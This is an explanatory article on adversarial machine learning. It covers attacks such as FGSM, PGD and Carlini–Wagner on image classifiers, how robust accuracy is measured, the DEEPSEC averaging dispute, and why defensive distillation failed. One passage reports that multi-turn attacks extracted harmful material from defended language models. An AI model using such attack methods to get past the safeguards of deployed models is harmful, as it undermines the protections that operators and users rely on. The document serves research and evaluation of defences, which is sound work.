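# The arms-race standard in adversarial machine learning: judging a new attack by the defences it defeats

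## Adversarial examples, attacks and defences

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make machine-learning systems fail, and how to prevent it. Researchers have long judged new work by an arms-race standard, under which a new attack advances the field when it defeats defences that withstood earlier attacks, and a new defence has to survive the attacks known so far. Most of the field's vocabulary comes from work on image classifiers, networks that take in a picture and return a label.

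An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet had labelled correctly. The pattern changed each colour value by roughly the smallest amount that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, so a person sees no difference, but GoogLeNet labelled the new picture a gibbon with high confidence. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a review of the field, opens with the same pair of pictures.

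Random noise harms a model's accuracy far less than changes found by searching for ones that fool it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, covered handwritten digits in random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, and the model still labelled about half of them correctly. Changes roughly a sixteenth of that size, chosen by an optimisation procedure, reduced accuracy to zero. An *attack* is a procedure that searches for adversarial examples against a given model, and a *defence* is a change to a model, its training or its inputs that aims to make attacks fail.

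Why should such small changes be enough? Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simple answer. Take a single linear unit, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker adds a perturbation η to the input x, the output becomes

$$w^\top (x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta .$$

Suppose an attacker may change each of a linear model's *n* inputs by at most ε. The attacker does the most damage by changing every input by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, which shifts the output by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with the number of inputs even though each change stays within ε, and a photograph has tens of thousands of inputs. Deep networks are not linear, but their designers make them behave in fairly linear ways because that makes them easier to train. Other explanations have been proposed, and theorists were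 still publishing on the problem in February 2026, when *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* appeared.

### Threat models and perturbation budgets

Calling a network "robust" means little without specifying which attacks it resists. An attacker with no limits could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. The *threat model* sets the limits by specifying what the attacker knows and may change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and argue that without a threat model a claimed defence is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

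For images, the usual limit on capability is a *perturbation budget*, written ε: the largest change to an input that the threat model allows, under a chosen distance. Two distances dominate. If x is the original image, x′ the altered one, and the index *i* runs over every colour value in the picture, they are

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|x'-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}.$$

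The first, ℓ∞, measures only the largest single change. Image files store each colour value (the red, green or blue of one pixel) as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale this range to 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 levels. For example, a red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128.

The second distance, ℓ2, limits the overall size of the change, and the attacker chooses how to distribute it across the colour values. An ℓ2 limit of 1.5 lets the attacker move one value all the way from 0 to 1 and still change others, whereas an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 forbids moving any value that far. Conversely, moving all 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour image by 8/255 satisfies the ℓ∞ limit but produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, which exceeds 1.5. Because each limit allows some changes that the other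 forbids, robustness under one does not automatically carry over to the other.

An attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the defence's stated threat model. Carlini and colleagues describe a hypothetical defence that claims to resist ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5. Someone who fools it with small ℓ∞ changes outside that limit has learned something useful about the system but has not broken the defence, because its designers never claimed it would resist such changes.

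These distances are convenient, but Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they match real threats poorly. Someone writing malware, for instance, does not care how many bytes change as long as the program still runs and the detector misses it. They argue for using the distances anyway because a model that fails against tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too.

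The two standard settings for an attacker's knowledge are *white-box*, where the attacker knows the model fully, and *black-box*, where the attacker sees only its outputs. Biggio and Roli's 2018 survey, *Wild Patterns*, also describes a *gray-box* setting between the two. The attacker knows roughly what kind of model is in use, trains a stand-in on similar data, and uses adversarial examples made for the stand-in against the real model. This can work because, as Szegedy and colleagues found, a fair share of the adversarial examples made for one network also fool others, even ones trained on different data.

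Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to assume the white-box case. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about how it works except a small, replaceable secret such as a key. A defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should also withstand one who knows less, but the reverse does not follow.

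Goals come in two kinds. An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A *targeted* attack has to produce one particular wrong answer, as when Szegedy and colleagues altered a varied set of photographs so that a network called AlexNet labelled every one of them "ostrich". (Some of the security literature uses "targeted" for attacks on particular users or samples, and Biggio and Roli keep to that usage.)

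A claim about a defence is testable when it states the accuracy, the distortion metric and bound, and the attacker's access. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives the example of 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ distortion with ε = 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access.

### Two gradient attacks

Training a network means adjusting its parameters, θ, to reduce the loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the network gives a poor answer for input x with correct label y. A gradient attack uses the same technique as training, but holds θ fixed and changes x to increase the loss.

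The *fast gradient sign method*, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced and used on the panda, does this in one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient ∇ₓL holds one number per colour value, showing how the loss would respond if that value rose slightly. The sign function throws away the size of each number and keeps only its direction, +1 or −1. Every colour value then moves by the full ε in whichever direction hurts. For a targeted attack, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the mirror image, which steps towards a low loss on the label the attacker wants:

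$$x' = x - \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{\text{target}})\big).$$

The method requires only one gradient computation. On MNIST, a standard handwritten-digit dataset, it gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9% at ε = 0.25. This is a large perturbation, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people could still read them easily. For the simplest two-class linear model, the method finds the most damaging change that ε allows. For a deep network, it only approximates that change because it treats a nonlinear function as linear. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method was designed to be fast, not to find the best possible perturbation.

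*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) repairs this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^t} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here xᵗ is the image after *t* steps, α is the step size, and 𝒮 is the set of perturbations within the budget. Π is projection, which moves an image that has left the allowed region back to the nearest allowed point. Under ℓ∞ this means clipping each colour value's change to the budget, so if the budget is 8, a value 9 levels from the original is moved back to 8 levels from it. The search usually starts from a random point inside the region, and an attacker can run it many times from different starts and keep the best result.

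Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) central to the field. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist that gradient methods would not find. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

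The same experiments show why any score depends so much on the choice of attack. Mądry and colleagues had built their network by *adversarial training*, in which a model learns from adversarial examples generated as it trains. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels.

| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
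| Fast gradient sign method | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Nothing about the network changed between one row and the next. The quantity that everyone would like to know is the *true robust accuracy*, the share of inputs that no allowed change can make the model misclassify:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\, f(x') = y \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \mathcal{D}(x,x') \le \varepsilon \,\big],$$

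where f is the classifier and 𝒟 the chosen distance. Nobody can check every x′. What an experiment delivers is the *measured robust accuracy*, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attacks that someone actually tried. That is an upper bound on the true figure. A better attack can push it down, as the table shows, and a weak one leaves it flatteringly high. The *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its goal, has the matching weakness, since a low rate may reflect a strong defence or a poor attack. Only a certificate, a mathematical guarantee for a given input, bounds the true figure from below.

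### Where the phrase "arms race" comes from

People were describing spam filtering as an arms race before anyone had fooled a deep network with an image. Fawcett, in *“In vivo” spam filtering*, wrote that spammers were in a perpetual "arms race" with filters, and credited earlier sources for the idea. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described the process in more detail in *Adversarial Classification*. Simple statistical filters worked well at first, but spammers learned to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation. Filter designers adjusted, and spammers found new tricks. The paper lists "similar arms races" in fraud detection, network intrusion and web search, among other fields.

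Dalvi and colleagues turned this into a formal two-player game. The adversary looks for the changes that will get a spam message through at the least loss to itself, and makes them only if the gain exceeds that loss. The classifier then plays its best reply to that strategy. The researchers mostly studied one move by each side and assumed that each player knew everything about the other.

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has perfect knowledge of the filter. Its attacker can only send messages and see which ones the filter blocks, an early version of black-box access. The paper proved that, for some common types of filter, a manageable number of these queries is enough to find a message that gets through with close to the smallest possible change. A companion paper by Lowd and Meek, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*,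 measured how many innocent words a spammer has to add to get half of the currently blocked spam past either of two filters. It took 150 words or fewer without feedback from the filter, and 30 with test queries. Frequently retraining the filter helped as a defence.

Later writers took from this history a distinction between reactive and proactive races. Biggio, Fumera and Roli drew it explicitly in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017; journal version April 2014), and Biggio and Roli framed their survey around it. In a *reactive* race, each side responds to the other's last move. The attacker studies the system and devises an attack, then the designer studies the attack and patches the system. In a *proactive* race, the designer models a likely adversary, simulates its attacks, measures the damage and fixes the important weaknesses before release.

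Biggio, Corona and colleagues use image spam as their standard example of a reactive arms race. In the mid-2000s, spammers began putting their text inside images, which text filters could not read. Designers responded with software that extracted the text and with signatures of known spam images. Spammers added random visual noise to defeat both, and researchers then trained classifiers on the visual features of the images themselves. The volume of image spam later fell. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) notes that the filters may have helped, but image spam was also slow to produce and expensive to send, so the disappearance of an attack does not necessarily show that a defence was good. According to the same chapter, the proactive approach cannot account for unknown features of the adversary and mainly buys time by making each new attack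 take more effort.

Research on adversarial examples fits this scheme a little awkwardly, because researchers publish both the attacks and the defences. For the owner of a deployed system, a published attack is proactive because a researcher found the weakness, perhaps before a criminal did. Within the research literature, the race is often reactive, with each attack designed to defeat the latest defence. The arms-race standard measures an attack's success in this race between papers.

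Researchers today describe the pattern much as the spam fighters did. In *Powering Up Capability Evaluations*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Casper (2024) called the previous decade of work an arms race, or a "game of cat and mouse", in which new attacks quickly and reliably broke new defences. This had just happened to a new defence of his own. Less than a month after he and his co-authors released language models trained with it, researchers at the company Scale AI were using fairly simple attacks, spread over several turns of conversation, to get harmful material from the models.

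Casper also passed on a remark by Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published defences, that "we wrote over 9,000 papers in 10 years and got nowhere." It was a workshop quip, and a guide Carlini co-authored in 2019 is milder, calling progress on defences "comparatively slow". But many of those papers must have counted as advances under the arms-race standard when they came out, since they defeated defences that had held until then. That is hard to reconcile with "nowhere" unless defeating a defence and getting closer to a robust model are partly separate achievements.

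## Why fooling a defended network counts as an advance

Defeating a defence changes what people know about a network but not the network itself. An attack can therefore be an advance without bringing anyone closer to a robust model. Writing true and measured robust accuracy in the same form helps show how large the advance is.

Let c(x′, y) equal 1 if the network f gives the input x′ its correct label y, and 0 if it does not. True robust accuracy is the mean, over inputs, of the worst result that any allowed change can produce:

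$$R(f) = \operatorname*{mean}_{(x,y)} \; \min_{x' :\, \mathcal{D}(x,x') \le \varepsilon} c(x', y).$$

If an attack can change each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 8 levels, each value has up to 17 possibilities. One picture then has up to 17^3,072 allowed versions, far too many to check.

An attack *a* is a shortcut. It takes the picture x and returns a single candidate, a(x). If researchers have a set A of attacks and keep the most damaging result for each picture, the measured robust accuracy is

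$$U_A(f) = \operatorname*{mean}_{(x,y)} \; \min_{a \in A} c(a(x), y).$$

Both formulas take a minimum, but the second takes it over a handful of candidates from the region that the first covers completely. A minimum over fewer candidates cannot be lower. So U is at least as high as R whatever the attacks are, as long as they stay within the budget. A new attack *b* only adds a candidate for each picture, which gives

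$$R(f) \;\le\; U_{A \cup \{b\}}(f) \;\le\; U_A(f).$$

As more attacks are added to the evaluation of a fixed network on a fixed set of test pictures, measured robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same. Its highest possible value is the network's ordinary accuracy, which is the accuracy measured under an "attack" that leaves every picture unchanged.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that a robustness score is an unusual measurement. An ordinary test score is right on average, and more test data makes it more precise. But a robustness score overstates how robust the network is, and only better attacks, not more test pictures, can remove that error.

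The drop from one bound to the next is also a natural measure of an advance. It equals the share of inputs on which the new attack succeeds and every earlier attack fails, so it can be large only if many inputs withstood every earlier attack.

### Why undefended networks stopped separating attacks

Once an attack has brought a network's accuracy down to 0%, U and R are both zero, and no later attack can reveal more about that network at that budget. Undefended image classifiers reached this point early. The fast gradient sign method brought a simple digit classifier very close to 0% in 2014, and by 2018 Uesato and colleagues could take an undefended classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to 0% with a budget of only 2 levels out of 255.

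Two attacks that both succeed every time are tied, so researchers had to compare them in other ways. One is distortion, the size of the change an attack needs. For attacks with no fixed budget, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distance to the adversarial examples found, because the success rate should always be 100%. The quantity behind this yardstick is the average distance to the *nearest* adversarial example:

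$$\operatorname*{mean}_{(x,y)} \; \min_{x' :\, f(x') \neq y} \mathcal{D}(x, x').$$

An attack also sets an upper limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which cannot be further away than the one the attack found. Finding smaller changes is therefore the same kind of achievement as lowering U, and it remains possible on undefended networks, though the gains can be modest. For example, starting the search from a random point near the picture can cut the required distortion by about 10%.

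Researchers also judge attacks by their speed and the number of queries they need. A white-box attack on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converges within 100 or 1,000 steps at a perturbation budget of 8 levels, whereas black-box attacks often need far more queries, sometimes over 100,000. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the label that a network returns, often finds changes about as small as the best white-box attacks do, but it needs many more queries.

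Such savings matter a great deal to an attacker who pays for each query, but they reveal little about robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that a network is not more robust just because finding adversarial examples for it takes ten seconds instead of one. By the same reasoning, an attack that only does what earlier attacks did, ten times faster, has not shown that any network is weaker than people thought.

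The robustness of a defended network is an open question, unlike that of an undefended one. If a defended network scores 75% against every known attack and nobody has a certificate for it, its true robust accuracy could be anything from 0% to 75%. A new attack can narrow that range by lowering the upper bound.

### An advance with no better success rate

Success rates alone can hide such an advance. Suppose a defended network labels four pictures correctly, and two attacks have the following results.

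| Picture | After attack A | After attack B | After the better attack for that picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | correct | correct | correct |
| 3 | wrong | correct | wrong |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 25% |

If A came first, it left the network's measured robust accuracy at 50%. B alone also leaves it at 50%, but B fools the network on picture 1, where A failed, so the two attacks together lower the bound on robust accuracy to 25%. Comparing their success rates would miss this improvement, as would averaging the two accuracies, which gives 50% again. B would have been just as much of an advance if it had fooled the network on picture 1 alone, with half of A's success rate.

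*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* accordingly advises researchers to run many attacks and report the mean over the best attack for each image, and the guide by Carlini and colleagues repeats the advice. The difference lies in the order of two operations:

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x} \min_{a} c(a(x), y) \;\le\; \min_{a} \operatorname*{mean}_{x} c(a(x), y) \;\le\; \operatorname*{mean}_{a} \operatorname*{mean}_{x} c(a(x), y).$$

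In the example, the left-hand figure is 25% and the other two are 50%. The middle figure describes an attacker who must use the same attack on every picture, but a white-box attacker can run both attacks on their own copy of the network and keep whichever result works for each picture.

Reporting results this way also avoids the common but fruitless comparison in which one defence does better against attack X and another against attack Y. Defences under the same threat model are instead compared by one number, the accuracy each retains after the best attack on each input.

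With real attacks, the order often matters little. Carlini and colleagues note that the strongest single attack usually comes close to the per-input figure. Uesato and colleagues, for example, attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with PGD and with SPSA, a method that needs no gradient because it makes small random changes to an image and measures how the output responds. The network's accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA. PGD failed and SPSA succeeded on only 0.2% of the images, so using both attacks lowers the bound to about 46.8%.

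SPSA contributed almost nothing on that network. Against PixelDefend, a defence that adjusts a picture to look more like the training data before classifying it, the same attack reduced accuracy from 75% to about 10%. Neither result alone measures SPSA's strength, because an attack's contribution depends on the network and on what earlier attacks have already found there. Carlini and colleagues warn that no attack is strongest on every model.

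### DEEPSEC and the trouble with averages

In 2019 Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC, a platform that reimplemented many published attacks and defences so that researchers could compare them systematically. It scored each defence by its average result across attacks. Carlini (2019) objected in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* that a defence's security should be judged by the most effective attack against it, not by its average result.

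Average accuracy across attacks is a flawed measure of a defence because it depends on how many weak attacks the evaluators include. In the example of the four pictures, adding a third attack that is broken and never changes any label raises the average from 50% to about 67%, although the network is unchanged. The per-input worst case stays at 25%. Someone who wanted to make a defence look better could therefore raise its average by adding more weak attacks.

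DEEPSEC also averaged results across different threat models, which doesn't match how any attacker would proceed. Carlini explained that a score of 60% would mean the attacker fails 60% of the time after picking a distance at random (ℓ∞ 50% of the time, ℓ2 45%, and ℓ0, which counts how many values change, 5%) and then picking a random attack designed for that distance.

The choice of measure affected the rankings. On CIFAR-10, DEEPSEC ranked NAT, a weak form of adversarial training, best on average. But when attacks were aimed directly at each defence, NAT had been less accurate under every distance metric than the PGD-based training of Mądry and colleagues. DEEPSEC also described all the defences it studied as "more or less" effective, though according to Carlini most had 0% accuracy against the best attacks then known.

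Carlini (2019) criticised DEEPSEC's use of averages in a public GitHub thread, *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis*, and DEEPSEC's developers defended their approach. They agreed that security is a worst-case guarantee but wanted to measure a "statistical" kind as well. They wrote that people reasonably consider Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP, although neither is safe from every attack. Carlini replied that worst-case accuracy already allows such comparisons between imperfect defences. At the same perturbation budget, it was about 45% for the network of Mądry and colleagues and 9% for PixelDefend.

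Carlini's reply settles the question of ranking, but the Windows example has some merit. A company might well want to know how often its users will be harmed by the attackers they actually meet, and an average could answer that if its weights matched how often those attackers use each method. DEEPSEC's weights depended on which attacks its developers had implemented, so its average did not answer that question either.

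The developers also objected, in a second thread with Carlini (2019), that nobody can prove an attack designed for a particular defence is the best possible one. This is true, but any attack that respects the threat model gives a valid upper bound on the defence's robustness, even if a better attack exists. The lowest bound so far is the most informative.

DEEPSEC is a messy test of averaging, however, because it had many other flaws. Its developers made adversarial examples on an undefended network and replayed them on the defended ones. Carlini compared this to judging one cipher by the exact pattern that breaks another. Several attacks were also weaker than they should have been. For example, DEEPSEC reported that the fast gradient sign method succeeded 30.4% of the time on a handwritten-digit network, but when Carlini reimplemented the attack and ran it on the same model, it succeeded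 66% of the time. The network meant to represent Mądry and colleagues' defence was too small and had trained for 20 passes through the data instead of the 83 it needed.

Any of these faults could have helped NAT rank first, and Carlini suggested that the badly trained network might explain the result. So we can't tell from the DEEPSEC episode how much averaging alone distorted the ranking. The case against averages is based on arithmetic, which holds even when every attack and defence works as intended.

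### One success against many failures

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* notes that an attacker has to show only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A claim that a network keeps at least 75% accuracy is false as soon as any set of attacks brings the bound U below 75% (leaving aside sampling error in a small test set). If U stays above 75% after a thousand attacks, the claim may be true, but R could still be zero.

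Computer security in general has the same problem. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that we can observe that a system is insecure by watching it fail, but can never observe that it is secure. He mentions a six-letter lowercase password that he had used at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which may mean that the password is safe or only that nobody has guessed it yet.

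Herley also concludes that a successful attack can refute the claim that a measure is *sufficient* for security, by breaking a system that uses it. Nobody can refute the claim that a measure is *necessary*, because that would require a system that lacks the measure and that people know to be secure. New attacks can therefore provide reasons to add countermeasures, but no observation can provide a reason to drop one, so useless precautions pile up.

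Most claims about defences against adversarial examples are that some measure is sufficient, such as that a certain preprocessing step is enough to keep accuracy at some level against perturbations up to a certain size. The arms-race standard works on these claims because an attack can disprove them. An attack cannot show in the same way that part of a defence, such as a layer of the network, was unnecessary, because a network that survives every known attack without that layer may still not be robust.

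Herley's argument needs some adjustment for this field. He considers everything that unknown attackers might ever do. A perturbation budget replaces that with a definite mathematical question about a finite set of images, which a certificate can settle for particular inputs. Herley allows for proofs but stresses that they rest on assumptions about what an attacker can do, and here the assumption is that the attacker stays within the budget. Robustness in this narrow sense can therefore be proved in principle. Proving it is harder than refuting it, because a proof has to cover the whole region, while a refutation requires only one successful search.

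Failed attacks do count for something, and how much depends on how likely the attack was to succeed if there was anything to find. Suppose an attack would find an adversarial example for a given picture with probability *p* if one exists. Each time the attack fails, the odds that the picture is safe go up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

If an attack had a 90% chance of breaking a flawed defence, its failure makes the odds that the defence is sound ten times better, but if the chance was only 0.1%, the odds improve by just 0.1%. Random testing can easily be that weak. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails on one random input in a billion, which a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching.

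A new defence earns credit for surviving attacks only if those attacks were likely to find its weaknesses, and the usual evidence that an attack can find weaknesses is that it has beaten other defences. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing any new attack on defences already known to fail, or on networks built to be weak, before treating its failure against a new defence as evidence that the defence works. But an attack's chance of finding a weakness, *p*, also depends on the defence, which can lower it.

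### Robust or merely obscure

Uesato and colleagues built their paper around this possibility. They defined a network's *obscurity* to an attack as the gap between the true risk and the risk that the attack measures. In terms of accuracy, for a single attack *a*, that is

$$\text{obscurity}(f, a) = U_{\{a\}}(f) - R(f).$$

A network can score well against an attack because it has few adversarial examples or because the attack fails to find them. Nobody can compute exactly how many inputs have adversarial examples that the attack missed, because that requires knowing the network's true robustness, but any stronger attack gives a minimum. If a stronger attack lowers accuracy from 75% to 10%, the first attack must have missed adversarial examples for at least 65% of the inputs.

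They first confirmed that several defences withstood the kind of attack used in the original evaluations, then tried stronger attacks within the same budget.

| Defence | Data and budget | Accuracy in the original kind of test | Accuracy after a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 75% | about 10% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2 levels | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2 levels | 36% | about 1% |
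| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2 levels | 75% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 47% | just under 47% |

The most instructive case is the denoiser, a network trained to clean up a picture before it reaches the classifier. It had won a competition in which it faced more than 100 attacks, all by people who could not see the model and did not know which defence it used. That was a success in the competition's setting, but the failure of those attacks showed almost nothing about what an attacker with full knowledge could do. The denoiser's own paper reported a "white-box" evaluation, but it relied on adversarial examples made for the undefended classifier. When Uesato and colleagues treated the denoiser and the classifier as one network and ran ordinary PGD on the whole, accuracy fell to zero.

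Uesato and colleagues also argued that one can often guess which scores will collapse by asking whether the test would have found adversarial examples if the network had them. A search that follows gradients will struggle with a defence that has no usable gradients, and examples made for a different network need not work on this one. They suspected four of the five defences in the table on such grounds, and those four failed, while adversarial training held up. Five hand-picked cases are suggestive at best, and they called their own evidence on adversarial training "far from conclusive". Still, a win over a defended network is informative even when the attack uses well-known techniques, because it shows how much of an earlier score came from obscurity.

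### A falling score and a weakening network

Networks are not getting less robust, although a string of broken defences can give that impression. Publishing an attack on f does not change R(f) and only moves U(f) closer to it.

Progress on the defenders' side has to come from new networks. If F is the set of networks that researchers have published so far, the best score on record is

$$\max_{f \in F} U_A(f).$$

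Adding attacks to A can only lower this record, and adding networks to F can only raise it. Suppose two networks score 50% and 44%. A new attack lowers their scores to 46% and 41%, and then a third network scores 52% with the new attack included. The record has risen from 50% to 52% even though both older scores fell, an improvement that a count of broken defences would miss.

The record can also mislead in the other direction, because the network with the highest U may not have the highest R. Picking the top score favours robust networks, but it also favours networks whose weaknesses the current attacks miss. For example, a defence called thermometer encoding changes how the network represents each colour value. Combined with adversarial training, its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80% at the usual budget of about 8 levels. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reduced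 that to 30% with a better attack. Adversarial training alone stood at 47%, so the apparent leader scored lower than the simpler method it built on.

Old scores therefore need correcting as attacks improve. If a paper claimed 99% and later work brought the figure down to 80%, Carlini and colleagues want later comparisons with that defence to use 80%, because "the original result is wrong." When a new defence beats its rivals' corrected scores, its own score is still untested.

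### What the inference assumes

The bound holds only for attacks that stay within the threat model, because an attack that breaks its limits can push measured accuracy below the true figure. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attack code that let changes exceed a limit of 8/255 by up to 20 times. The budget must also be small enough that the correct label stays the same. DEEPSEC included ℓ∞ budgets of 0.5 and more, at which an attacker can turn any picture solid grey, so no classifier could do better than guess.

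A researcher who attacks a defence also has to attack the right network. The undertrained copy in DEEPSEC had its own true robust accuracy, so defeating it does not establish how robust the network that Mądry and colleagues trained is. Bugs can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) corrected one line of the evaluation code for a defence called SABRE, and SABRE's robust accuracy fell to 0%.

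Comparisons between attacks need the same inputs and enough runs to separate a real difference from luck. DEEPSEC reported that a simple attack succeeded 39% of the time against its adversarially trained network, and that a stronger, iterative version succeeded only 16.3% of the time. Carlini found that the simple attack had been tested only on the 134 pictures with which it had already fooled the undefended network, while the iterative one had been tested on 1,000, so the simple attack had succeeded about 52 times and the iterative one 163 times. He also ran DEEPSEC's version of the fast gradient sign method 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, enough to obscure many of the differences between the attacks DEEPSEC had compared.

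Comparing defences requires equal scrutiny of each, which is harder to arrange. A defence that several teams have attacked for months will tend to have a lower U than one that only its inventors have tested, even if the two are equally robust. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers proposing new defences, one re-evaluated existing ones.

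## How an attack is built to defeat a particular defence

To re-evaluate a defence, a researcher usually has to find out why the known attacks fail against it and then change them. The result is an *adaptive attack*, designed with knowledge of the particular defence it targets. A *static attack* is reused unchanged against each new defence. A defence from 2015 shows how different their results can be.

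### Defensive distillation

Most attacks follow a network's gradients, so Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reasoned in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* that a network with smaller gradients would be harder to fool. If the output barely responds to small changes in the input, an attacker should need to make larger changes. To make the gradients smaller, they adapted distillation, a training method that engineers use to compress a large network into a small one.

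The method depends on the last step of a classifier. The network first computes a score for each class, called a *logit* and written Z. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities F that add up to 1. Distillation adds a temperature T:

$$F_i = \frac{e^{Z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j/T}}.$$

A high temperature T makes the probabilities more even, and T = 1 gives the ordinary softmax. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as T = 100, and records the probabilities it gives for each training picture (say, 80% a seven and 20% a one). The defender then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and uses this second network with T set to 1.

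Defensive distillation cut the success rate of a targeted attack from about 95% to 0.5% on handwritten digits (MNIST) and from 88% to 5% on CIFAR-10. Papernot and colleagues also found that, with the right settings, it could shrink the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

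The gradients shrank because the temperature changed between training and use. Suppose training makes the network rate the right digit 22,000 times as likely as the next one, a ratio of about e¹⁰. At T = 1, this takes a gap of 10 between the two logits. At T = 100, the softmax first divides the logits by 100, so the gap must be 1,000. When the defender sets T back to 1, the softmax receives the full gap of 1,000 and gives the wrong digit a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴³⁴. This is too small for the 32-bit numbers that networks usually use, so the computer rounds it to zero.

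That starves an attack of gradient. At T = 1 the softmax has the derivatives

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial Z_i} = F_i(1-F_i), \qquad \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial Z_j} = -F_i F_j \quad (i \ne j).$$

If one probability is exactly 1 and the others are exactly 0, these derivatives are all zero. An attack that works backwards from the probabilities to the pixels multiplies by them, so it gets a gradient of zero and no direction to move in. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

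Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the largest one largest, so a network changed only in that way would label every picture exactly as before. Its measured robust accuracy would rise while its true robust accuracy stayed the same. Researchers call this *gradient masking*, because the defence hides the gradients that attacks follow without removing the adversarial examples.

An attack that fails against a defence is easy to repair once someone has found the cause. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) revived a standard attack against defensive distillation by artificially shrinking the inputs to the softmax and making two other minor changes. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of digits and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average.

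The fast gradient sign method still failed after the same kind of repair, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. The attack that Papernot and colleagues had used in their original tests had two versions, which failed for different reasons. The version that used probabilities had no usable gradient. The version that used logits gave equal weight to every change in a logit, including changes for labels too unlikely to matter, and distillation magnified those changes. A designer who saw several attacks fail could easily have mistaken the failures for strong evidence of robustness.

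### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner went on to design attacks that do not depend on the softmax at all. For a picture x and a target label t, the ℓ2 version searches for a perturbation δ that solves

$$\text{minimise } \ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n,$$

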